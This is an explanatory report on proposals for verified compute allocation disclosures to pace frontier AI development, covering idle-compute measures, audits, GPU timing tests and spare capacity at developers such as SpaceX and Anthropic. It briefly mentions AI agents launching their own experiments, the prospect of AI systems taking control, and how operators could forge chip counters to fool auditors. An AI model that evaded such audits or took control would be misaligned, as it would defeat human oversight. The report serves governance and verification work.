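| Monitoring for misuse and similar checks | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, text, the workloads it monitors |

The links between jobs matter because an AI agent can start its own experiments, and an auditor must be able to trace these back. The log omits the text of exchanges under "zero data retention" agreements, in which a company promises not to keep a customer's data. For those exchanges, the auditor can see how much compute a customer used but not what for.

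The company then converts all GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100e-hours. One research job in the proposal's sample log used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, or about 240,000 H100e-hours by peak eight-bit speed. The choice of conversion ratio can considerably change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H200s for research and 100,000 GB300s for customers, all continuously. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H200s by peak speed and 8 by the inference index described earlier, so research takes 29% of the compute by peak speed and 11% by the index. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios so readers can see the effect of this choice.

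Next, AI systems and staff sort the workloads by purpose, mainly into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms, and generating or filtering data. It also includes research that benefits both safety and capability, a convention Anthropic also used for its own figures in September. The company then estimates its idle compute.

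Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company that is not pacing and one for a company that is.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' requests that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customers' requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
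| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They describe the 2% as part of the 19%, but the column adds up to 100% only if the two are separate. They also count the 2% towards the capabilities total, which is 66% without pacing and 20% with pacing.

Every two weeks, the company would publish a report containing:

- the overall allocation
- the methods used to estimate and audit it
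- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate
- the conversion ratios between chips
- descriptions of a number of projects outside capabilities research, for example 30

The company would choose these projects at random, in proportion to their compute. If the 30 draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of this compute has a 96% chance of appearing in a given report (1 − 0.9^30), and one that uses a hundredth has a 26% chance. Over a year of 26 reports, even the smaller project would almost certainly appear. The sample is a good way to find a large project in the wrong category if the description is honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise the mistake.

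Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to check both that the compute it can see is allocated as claimed and that the company is using no other compute. The log helps mainly with the first check. To rule out hidden compute, the auditor also needs an inventory of the company's chips.

### What counts as idle

Larsen and Dean define idle compute as compute that "is not turned on or is not in use". Their examples are hot spares, downtime, and new racks that have not started work, all cases in which the chips have no job. The log records the hours that each workload used but has no field for device activity, such as SM activity or tensor-pipe activity. A chip that is assigned to a job but waiting for data therefore appears to count as used. A company that measured activity could classify the same chip as "not in use", so two companies could apply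 the definition differently.

The reported idle share could be much lower than the share of time accelerators do nothing. Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators, of which 20 are spares, 30 are out of order and 20 are in new racks. It reports 7% idle. If jobs on the other 930 leave their chips waiting a tenth of the time, the accelerators do nothing for about 16% of all hours. The reported idle share is thus roughly 100% minus wall-time utilisation, measured against all installed chips. By that measure, about 26.5% of the University of Chicago cluster's GPU-hours were idle.

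The 7% in the proposal's example is illustrative and does not come from any company's measurements. Larsen and Dean use the same figure in both invented disclosures, although moving compute from training to serving customers would probably change it, because customer demand varies over the day.

The total amount of idle compute also doesn't show how much of it a company could use, because spares, broken chips and new racks aren't equally ready to work. Spares can start immediately, for example, but broken chips can't.

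New racks can also distort the other percentages. If capabilities research uses 200 of a company's 1,000 accelerators, its share is 20%. When another 250 arrive but are not yet in service, the share falls to 16%, although the research continues unchanged. Because the report lists idle compute separately, readers can subtract it from the total and recover the original 20%.

Counting stalled chips as used makes a limit on capabilities research stricter for an inefficient company, because the hours its research jobs spend waiting count in full. But the company can do more computation within the limit by making those jobs more efficient. If it raises their MFU from 20% to 40%, they perform twice as much arithmetic in the same GPU-hours.

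Better algorithms have a similar effect, since they get more capability from the same amount of computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for pacing, partly for this reason. A fixed compute limit would therefore become less restrictive over time unless regulators lowered it.

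### Why a slowdown might need a ledger

Lifland argues that VCAD is crucial for nearly every pacing proposal short of shutting off the GPUs. He reasons that slowing AI development requires limits on its inputs, such as compute. Even proposals that require only safeguards need such limits, because there has to be a consequence for companies that don't comply, for example a pause on all training runs above a certain size. Someone then has to check that no data centre is doing such a run. Whatever the rule, a company could break it on compute that nobody monitors, so the auditor has to account for all of the company's compute.

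One of his examples is a rule that a company must wait before it uses a new model internally. To enforce it, an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model. The auditor would also have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' requests and make sure that the company does not receive the results of research done through the public service.

Lifland makes a good argument for a complete record of jobs, but a weaker one for the rest of the proposal. To enforce the waiting rule, an auditor needs to know which model each job uses. The auditor doesn't need to know whether a research project improves safety or capability, and the public doesn't need to see the percentages. Lifland accepts that publication is desirable rather than essential, and he rates his confidence in the whole argument as medium.

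Sorting work by purpose matters more for Lifland's other main claim, about research on algorithms. If a rule delays only large training runs, researchers can keep developing better methods in small experiments. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a store of unused improvements that could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumes, or that another country could steal. Each experiment is too small for a limit on the size of training runs to stop it. A limit on total capabilities compute would stop these experiments, but only if someone decides which ones count toward the total.

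Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities compute to 15% of a company's total compute. In their hypothetical example, this would reduce capabilities compute from 66% to 15% of the total, a cut of about three quarters. They roughly estimate that applying the limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research on AI, by one year. They expect a one-year delay to be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the time to agree on a more lasting policy. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

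The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also considers limits based on risk rather than on percentages of compute, under which companies could advance capabilities when they had a strong safety case. It calls a well-run version of this system ideal, but warns that risk assessments are subjective and so more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Percentages of compute leave less to an official's judgement, although someone still has to classify the research.

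Another alternative is to limit models rather than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For example, loss reflects only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning, so a model could improve greatly without any change in its loss.

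By Lifland's reasoning, a limit on loss would not replace the ledger either, because an auditor can measure the loss only of models it knows about and would still have to rule out undeclared ones. Lifland treats capability measurements as an addition to VCAD that is essential for some pacing proposals and useful for all of them.

### Which research counts as capabilities work

Larsen and Dean count research as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute outside the category.

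*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still have this effect when companies adjust or relabel their work to stay outside the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

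The simplest definition that meets all three requirements would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because they think public access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude some work from the total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

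The proposed definition is not meant to identify exactly the work that improves capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. It errs toward counting harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up AI progress, and it allows activities that need little compute to be ignored. If the two narrow categories prove too hard to judge, a regulator could count one or both as capabilities work.

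This preference protects the limit but disadvantages some safety research. A safety team whose work might also make models more capable would have to compete with the company's main training runs for the same 15%. An exemption would protect the team but, like the exclusions that Casper and colleagues propose, would reward mislabelling.

Such disputes matter more once a limit applies. In the invented disclosure without pacing, research outside the capabilities category takes 4% of compute, so reclassifying all of it would raise the capabilities share only from 66% to 70%. With pacing, that research takes 11%, so reclassifying it would raise the share from 20% to 31%, an increase of more than half.

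### Secrecy, cost and false reports

Regular disclosures could help a company's competitors. For example, a rise in research compute might reveal that a large training run had begun. The proposal partly limits this risk because its project descriptions cover only work outside capabilities research. Lifland would also accept reports that only auditors see. But such reports would lose one benefit that Larsen and Dean expect, which is that competitors and the public could trust a company that says it is slowing down.

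OpenAI faced the same choice when it published its perplexity scores. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Pachocki acknowledged that the scores let competitors see more clearly where the company stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, discusses commercial secrecy more generally. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend that developers publish information on five subjects:

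- the science of general AI progress
- how well AI can automate particular research tasks
- each company's progress towards automating its own research
- how companies manage the risks of automation, and related incidents
- the documents that describe how a model should behave

They argue that the leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical information, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. They think the public interest in information about a single company's automation outweighs the commercial harm of publishing it. They make an exception for some recent breakthroughs.

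Compute allocation is not one of the five subjects by name, although it could be part of a company's progress towards automation. Fist and colleagues would also leave most of this disclosure voluntary, with Congress requiring transparency only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. Larsen and Dean would go further by moving the disclosures from the SB 53 safety frameworks to financial reports or a dedicated law as soon as possible, because a false statement there would have more serious consequences.

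The two groups differ less on what a slowdown should involve. Both would have companies move resources away from the riskiest research, but Fist and colleagues would do this only if pacing becomes necessary, and only after automated AI research passes a threshold set in advance. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Under their plan, a ledger would be useful preparation even if no limit followed.

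A shared limit could also create legal problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a US law firm, warns that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the firm stresses the need to involve the government and perhaps pass a new exemption. A group of companies that used the reports to enforce a common limit would be making such an agreement, but a company that decided on its own to publish its allocation would not.

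The amount of work the reports require depends mainly on the classification and the audit. Schedulers already record which jobs hold which chips, and companies count customers' tokens for billing. But staff would have to describe up to 30 projects every two weeks, or up to 780 descriptions a year, and auditors would need enough access to check them. Westover and Sheffield's rule for small activities would reduce this work somewhat. Larsen and Dean think the early effort is worthwhile because later regulation would be quicker to write and easier to apply if companies had already tested the process.

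False reports are a more serious problem. Larsen and Dean list deception by executives, cooperation among staff that is hidden from the leadership, and pressure to meet the target in ways that defeat its purpose. They worry most about compute missing from the company's own records and capabilities work reported in the wrong category. In both cases, a report can mislead without an outright lie. They would therefore require companies to state explicitly that they are not doing either. They expect such statements to prompt internal checks, because chief executives and boards will want to be sure they are not signing something false.

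Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. That figure is an estimate rather than a trial result, as the scheme is still a proposal.

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, or 40% more than the limit allows. If it is a share of the reported figure, the true value would be at most about 16%. An error of 6% of all compute would also be almost as large as the 7% idle share in the example and larger than the 4% for non-capabilities research, so neither figure would be reliable on its own.

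### Checking GPUs without trusting the operator

An auditor who reads activity counters still has to trust the company that operates the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) points out that someone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no built-in log that would reveal this. The risk of tampering limits the value of measures such as Overall FLOP Utilization, which depend entirely on those counters.

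Monfared and colleagues examined whether an outsider could learn about a GPU's activity by giving it puzzles and timing the answers. If the GPU is busy with something else, it should take longer to respond. Each puzzle includes a new random value so that the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. They designed four kinds of test:

- **Parallel search.** The GPU tries many inputs to a mathematical function until one gives a result below a set value. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average. The functions also require a lot of memory, so the test occupies both the processing units and the memory.
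- **Sequential calculation.** The GPU performs a long chain of multiplications in which each step needs the previous result. Extra processing units can't shorten the chain.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies large random matrices, which it can do quickly only on its tensor cores. The outsider can check the answer with much less work than it took to produce.
- **Memory location.** The GPU processes data that should be in its own memory. If the data are elsewhere, they arrive more slowly and the answer takes longer.

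For the first three, the outsider chooses a minimum rate λ at which the GPU should complete rounds of puzzles, and repeats the test many times. After an allowance for network delay, the GPU passes if

average time per round ≤ 1 ÷ λ

When λ is one round every two seconds, the GPU passes if its rounds take two seconds or less on average. A slower average could mean that the GPU is running another program, that it is faulty, or that a different machine is solving the puzzles.

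Monfared and colleagues measured how the tests responded to competing programs, including a language model answering requests, and to pressure on the GPU's memory. They also measured the additional power the tests used. They conclude that changes in response time can reveal meaningful patterns of GPU use. The parallel search considerably increases heat and power use, while matrix multiplication is more efficient because it suits the hardware.

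The researchers describe their results as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and did not set out to design an enforcement system. A slow answer to a puzzle suggests that a GPU is busy, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers, so the tests could not replace the classification in a VCAD report. They might help an auditor check the report's idle category, since a working spare GPU listed as idle should answer promptly. However, the auditor can send puzzles only to chips it knows about.

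Other assessments also suggest that such tools are not close to routine use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* rates tests of computation and memory as probably practical, but notes many snags and the lack of a robust demonstration. It considers removing the fast network between server racks more clearly feasible. Replacing links of about 400 gigabytes per second with links of 100 megabytes per second, which are 4,000 times slower, would hamper training runs across many racks without any need to classify them. However, small experiments within one rack, the kind of research that Lifland wants to slow, could continue.

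The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is less optimistic. His survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that the technical tools are not yet ready. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

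## Whether the figures reveal spare capacity

A developer has spare capacity if its compute could do more work without displacing existing work. No utilisation figure measures this directly, because each can be low even when there is no room for another job.

### One cluster, four measures

Suppose a developer has installed 100,000 identical accelerators. Of these, 95% are available, and jobs occupy 90% of the available ones. Those occupied are active 70% of the time, and while active they reach 40% of their peak speed. The last two rows of the table give chip-equivalents. The cluster is active for as many total chip-hours as 59,850 chips that never paused, and it does as much arithmetic as 23,940 chips that always ran at peak speed.

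| Measure | Calculation | Chips or chip-equivalents | "Unused" share of the 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 100,000 × 0.95 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Allocated | 95,000 × 0.90 | 85,500 | 14.5% |
| Active | 85,500 × 0.70 | 59,850 | 40% |
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 59,850 × 0.40 | 23,940 | 76% |

The "unused" share of this cluster ranges from 5% to 76%, depending on the measure, but only 9,500 working chips (95,000 − 85,500) are free for a new job. A reader who interpreted the 76% as the share of free chips would expect 76,060 of them, about eight times the actual number.

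The 76,060 is the sum of four quantities, and the developer would need a different method to put each of them to work:

- **Out of service: 5,000 chips.** These need a repair, or have yet to enter service.
- **Free: 9,500 chips.** These can start work at once, although the operator may want to keep some in reserve.
- **Paused: 25,650 chip-equivalents.** Jobs hold these chips but leave them inactive 30% of the time. Another job can use the pauses only if the two can share a chip.
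- **Below peak: 35,910 chip-equivalents.** These chips are already working. Only better software, or a different kind of work, would get more arithmetic out of them.

Better software can free more chips than are idle in the cluster. If engineers raised the jobs' speed from 40% to 50% of peak and the pauses shrank in proportion, the same jobs would take a fifth less time. That would free the equivalent of 17,100 allocated chips, but only after the engineers had found the improvement.

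### From low utilisation to spare capacity

After reports that xAI was using 11% of its compute, Wccftech concluded that the company had "lots of headroom" to rent out. An inference of this kind depends on four premises:

1. The figure covers all the developer's hardware.
2. The gap between the figure and 100% is unused hardware.
3. The developer could put that hardware to work at the scale needed.
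4. The hardware could serve the activity that a rule limits. If the rule limits training, for example, idle chips matter because they could run training that the company has not declared.

### Hardware missing from the figure

People often apply a utilization figure to companies it does not cover. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, written by an employee of the compute vendor io.net, starts from Cast AI's figure of 5% GPU utilization at ordinary businesses but concludes that the biggest AI companies hoard hardware they barely use.

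A developer's own figure can also leave out rented chips or include chips that are not yet running. Across the industry, 20% to 40% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 may not have been running yet. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Counting chips that are not yet running as idle exaggerates spare capacity, while leaving out rented chips can hide it. If the developer in the example also rented 20,000 idle chips that its figure left out, it would have 29,500 free chips instead of 9,500.

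An auditor can largely solve this problem with a full inventory. The developer and its suppliers both have records of chip deliveries and cloud contracts, so the auditor can check the developer's inventory against the suppliers' bills.

Even a full inventory covers only the chips a developer has now, and the developer could rent more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The servers that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models themselves may add as much as 5%, and Google's and Meta's AI laboratories may add roughly 15%. So the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

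Most of the remaining compute is not spare either. Epoch AI says it probably goes to smaller language model developers, openly released models, recommendation systems and biology, among other uses. To get more chips, a large developer would have to outbid current users or wait for new chips, and both were difficult in 2026. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's Blackwell chips only in lots of at least 1,000, for at least a year.

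Over several years, the largest developers could gain a much larger share of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of it and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Renting more chips would also let a company do more research under the limit that Larsen and Dean set at 15% of its compute, since the limit rises with the total.

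### Gaps inside running jobs

The gap between a utilisation figure and 100% consists of free chips only if the figure counts chips. If it measures activity or arithmetic, much of the gap may come from chips that are already running jobs. In the example, pauses and below-peak speed account for four fifths of the 76,060 missing chip-equivalents. Memory speed often limits text generation, so a second job would slow down the first. GPUs that train one model together often pause too briefly for another job to start.

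Some of these gaps can still be recovered. Zhang and Liao describe a "Standby" mechanism on Alibaba's clusters that lets high-priority users temporarily release their GPUs and CPUs, keep their program's container in place, and take the hardware back when they need it. They also report that Runway raised its GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points with a separate program that decides when each job may start.

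A review that Zhang and Liao cite puts GPU utilisation in production clusters at companies such as Alibaba, SenseTime and Microsoft at 25% to 50%. A company at 25% might still have a job on every chip, so the gap between its utilisation and 100% is better evidence of how much capacity it might recover than of how much is free.

### Free chips in the wrong places

A working GPU with no job can still be unsuitable for a particular new job. According to an earlier study of Alibaba's clusters, summarised by Zhang and Liao, idle GPUs were not scarce overall, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching CPUs, were too far apart on the network for the job, or were reserved by a user. Leftover fractions of GPUs had become a minor problem compared with whole GPUs idling on different machines.

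Occupancy in the example is 90% whether the 9,500 free chips are grouped together or spread out, but their arrangement affects which jobs can start. If the 95,000 working chips are in servers of eight, there are 11,875 servers. The free chips could make up almost 1,190 empty servers next to each other, enough for a large training run. If they were instead spread out, one in each of 9,500 servers, no job that needs two or more GPUs in the same server could start.

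The operator may also need some of the free chips later. Suppose it keeps 1,900 as spares for failures and another 3,800 for the morning peak in customer demand. That leaves 3,800 chips available for permanent work.

Operators can sometimes overcome both obstacles. They can use the reserves for work that can stop at short notice, as Runway does by running research on its customer servers at night. They can also bring scattered chips together by stopping small jobs and restarting them elsewhere. Even without this, scattered chips could run many small experiments, since most jobs on large clusters need only a few GPUs. An outsider can therefore mostly ignore scattered chips when checking a rule against large training runs, but not when checking a limit on all capabilities research, which also covers small experiments.

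### Chips that suit other work

Tom's Hardware claims that SpaceX leased the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for inference because its mixture of GPU types made it unusable for training Grok. If so, the chips were spare capacity for serving customers but not for training a leading model, and a limit on training would have had little effect on their use.

This objection is weaker than it looks. xAI had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, so "could not" probably means that training the newest models there would have been inefficient. A developer can divide a mixed cluster into groups of identical chips and run smaller experiments on each. Chips that suit inference are also useful for research, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text.

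### From high utilisation to no spare capacity

Full occupancy does not mean a company has no spare capacity, either. If jobs in the example held all 95,000 working chips and paused 30% of the time, occupancy would be 100%, but the pauses would be equivalent to leaving 28,500 chips idle.

Shortages give users a reason to occupy chips they don't need. According to Exame, Microsoft can withdraw a customer's access to servers that stay idle for a few hours, a policy known as "use it or lose it". A customer that expects to need the servers next week can keep them by running unimportant work. Exame also links low utilisation to companies buying more capacity than they need because they fear losing access later.

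A company with no idle chips can also expand its research by reassigning chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most 7% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Ending free access and using that compute for research would have raised the combined share of research and internal use from about 66% to at most about 73%.

Taking compute from paying customers would be much more expensive. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in those six months from services that cost $2.38 billion to run, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent running them. A company would be unlikely to give up that revenue for a routine experiment, but it might for a model that it expects to put it ahead of its competitors.

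Companies also move compute between research projects. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google cut the compute of one of Noam Shazeer's teams in favour of another project. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring Shazeer back, and he left for OpenAI shortly after the cut.

Compute that a company moves from other work to research is not spare, because the other work has to stop. But a regulator who wants to know the most research a company could do has to count it. If 66% of a company's compute already goes to research, moving the rest could increase its research by about half without any new or idle chips.

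### Two companies at 70%

Suppose two companies each have 100,000 working H100s and report that their chips are active 70% of the time.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that jobs hold | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Activity of those chips | 100% | 70% |
| Average activity of all chips | 70% | 70% |
| Free chips | 30,000 in one block | None |

Company A can start a large training run immediately. Its 30,000 free chips, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. This is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about four fifths of the operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

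At company B, every chip works for seven seconds and then waits for three. The pauses add up to as much unused chip time as company A's free chips, but a new job can start only by sharing a chip or replacing another job. Even the five-second rule that Lei and colleagues use to identify idle GPUs would not detect these pauses. If engineers removed them all, company B could do the same work on 70,000 chips and leave the rest free, as at company A.

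The reported 70% is occupancy multiplied by the activity of occupied chips. An outsider who had both figures could tell the companies apart.

### The Colossus 1 lease

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) puts this at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. SpaceX controlled the data centre because it had acquired xAI in February, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool on most paid plans and ended the stricter limits that some subscribers faced at peak hours.

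Two weeks later, SpaceX confirmed in its share-offering document that it had spare capacity. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure". SpaceX kept the option of taking the capacity back for its own projects. It also wrote that it had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its obligations to customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026). SpaceX had an interest in presenting the lease as harmless to its own AI work, but false statements in a share-offering document can have legal consequences.

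Colossus 1 had spare capacity because its work moved elsewhere. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX was shifting its training to the newer Colossus 2. Grok 5 was in training there, according to a SpaceX document quoted by Willison (2026). A utilisation figure for Colossus 1 alone could have been high until the last job left, even though the company as a whole already had more chips than it needed.

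Before the announcement, outsiders had a rough count of SpaceX's chips and the reported MFU of 11%. The MFU was poor evidence of spare capacity to lease, because xAI could have been running all its chips inefficiently. Wccftech correctly concluded that there was spare capacity, but only after the deal was public, and it relied on the MFU, which did not support that conclusion.

Supply and demand were better clues to spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the two data centres had about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them at Colossus 1. A major expansion of Colossus 2 was planned. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) points out that Grok had far fewer users than competing products. An outsider could have guessed from this that the company would soon have chips to spare. But the company could also have used both sites fully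 for research, and no public information would have shown how many chips were free or when.

Leased capacity is no longer spare, but the owner can get it back when the lease ends. Elon Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if the deal ended.

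By October, the companies had expanded the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes a price of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Cape Fear Advisors report that neither side can give notice under one of the two main agreements until January 2027, or under the other until March 2027. SpaceX could therefore get the first chips back in about April 2027, unless the companies change the terms again.

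Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the leased Colossus capacity in Memphis would go mainly to inference. Because Anthropic shares its compute across all its work, serving customers from Memphis could free chips at other sites for research. An auditor who checked only the Memphis data centre would see no research there and could miss this effect.

### The resale of unneeded servers

In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who arrange GPU rentals and reported that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed. According to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, a Chinese-language summary, one well-known start-up was reselling compute even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business. Another broker had expected developers to rent out their clusters between training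 runs.

The accounts omit the start-up's name and the number of chips, and brokers benefit when more companies consider selling. But a sale is better evidence of spare capacity than a utilisation figure, because a company that rents out its servers has decided it can do without them for a time. Larger companies had made similar decisions. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in July that Meta planned to sell excess compute to competitors.

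Rental prices had given outsiders little sign of spare capacity. In October, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published data showing that H200 rental prices had risen 160% since January and B200 prices 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, but the research firm SemiAnalysis also found that prices for one-year H100 contracts had risen 60% in a year.

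A warning came shortly before the resale report. On 25 November, SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rental prices for Blackwell chips by up to 35%, according to *The Pump Before the Dump*, a commentary on the AI market (Waters, 2026). Five weeks earlier, Musk had told investors that other companies were pursuing SpaceX "relentlessly" for more compute.

Even in December, the price evidence was mixed. World Journal cites reports that prices for multi-year contracts had fallen sharply, but also a TechCrunch article of 3 December that found rental price indices fairly stable. The indices rely mostly on smaller cloud companies. If they are right, the problem may have been that chips were poorly distributed among companies, rather than that demand was too low. A market price reflects total supply and demand, so it can stay high while individual companies have servers they don't use.

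Contract terms gave outsiders a better reason to expect surpluses. Hindustan Times reported that established suppliers were demanding multi-year contracts and larger down payments. A start-up that needs a cluster for two months of training but has to rent it for two years will leave the chips idle at times unless it finds other work for them.

The largest developers also risk paying for computing capacity they don't use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade. About 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic could therefore have spare capacity, but outsiders would need usage data to know whether it does.

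### The figures an outsider would need

No single figure puts limits on a company's spare capacity. Five would be enough for a useful estimate:

1. **Working chips under the company's control, by type and site.** This includes rented chips and excludes those leased to others. The company would also list chips that are leased out, faulty or awaiting installation, with the earliest date each group could start work. Without this inventory, idle chips could be missing from every other figure.
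2. **Free chips for each hour of the period.** The lowest hourly number shows roughly how many chips could take on permanent work. The higher numbers show how many could do work that stops when demand returns. An average would hide the difference.
3. **The largest connected block of free chips, and the number in reserve.** The block limits the size of a new training run that could start without moving other jobs. The number in reserve shows how many free chips the company expects to need for failures and busy hours.
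4. **The average activity of chips that jobs hold.** This limits the idle time that better scheduling or chip sharing could recover. Without it, company B would appear to have nothing to spare.
5. **Compute by purpose.** This shows how much the company could move to research by reducing other work, even if it had no idle chips.

In the 100,000-chip example, these figures give three limits:

Free for permanent work: 9,500 − 5,700 in reserve = 3,800 chips

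Free for any work: 95,000 − 85,500 = 9,500 chips

Free or recoverable from pauses: 95,000 − 59,850 = 35,150 chip-equivalents

If customers' jobs hold 40% of the allocated chips, the company could also move up to 34,200 chips to research by shutting down its services. Adding that number to the 35,150 would count some time twice, because the chips serving customers also pause.

Although developers publish MFU more often than any other measure, it is not among the five figures. It helps to estimate how much arithmetic the free chips could do, or how much a company might gain from better software, but it does not show whether any chips are free.

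The VCAD reports proposed by Larsen and Dean would list compute by purpose and the total idle share, and auditors would need an inventory to check these figures. The proposal does not include hourly values, the size of free blocks or the activity of allocated chips. Schedulers already hold most of the data for the first two. Activity data has to come from counters on the chips, which a company could falsify, so the limit of 35,150 would be the hardest of the three to verify.
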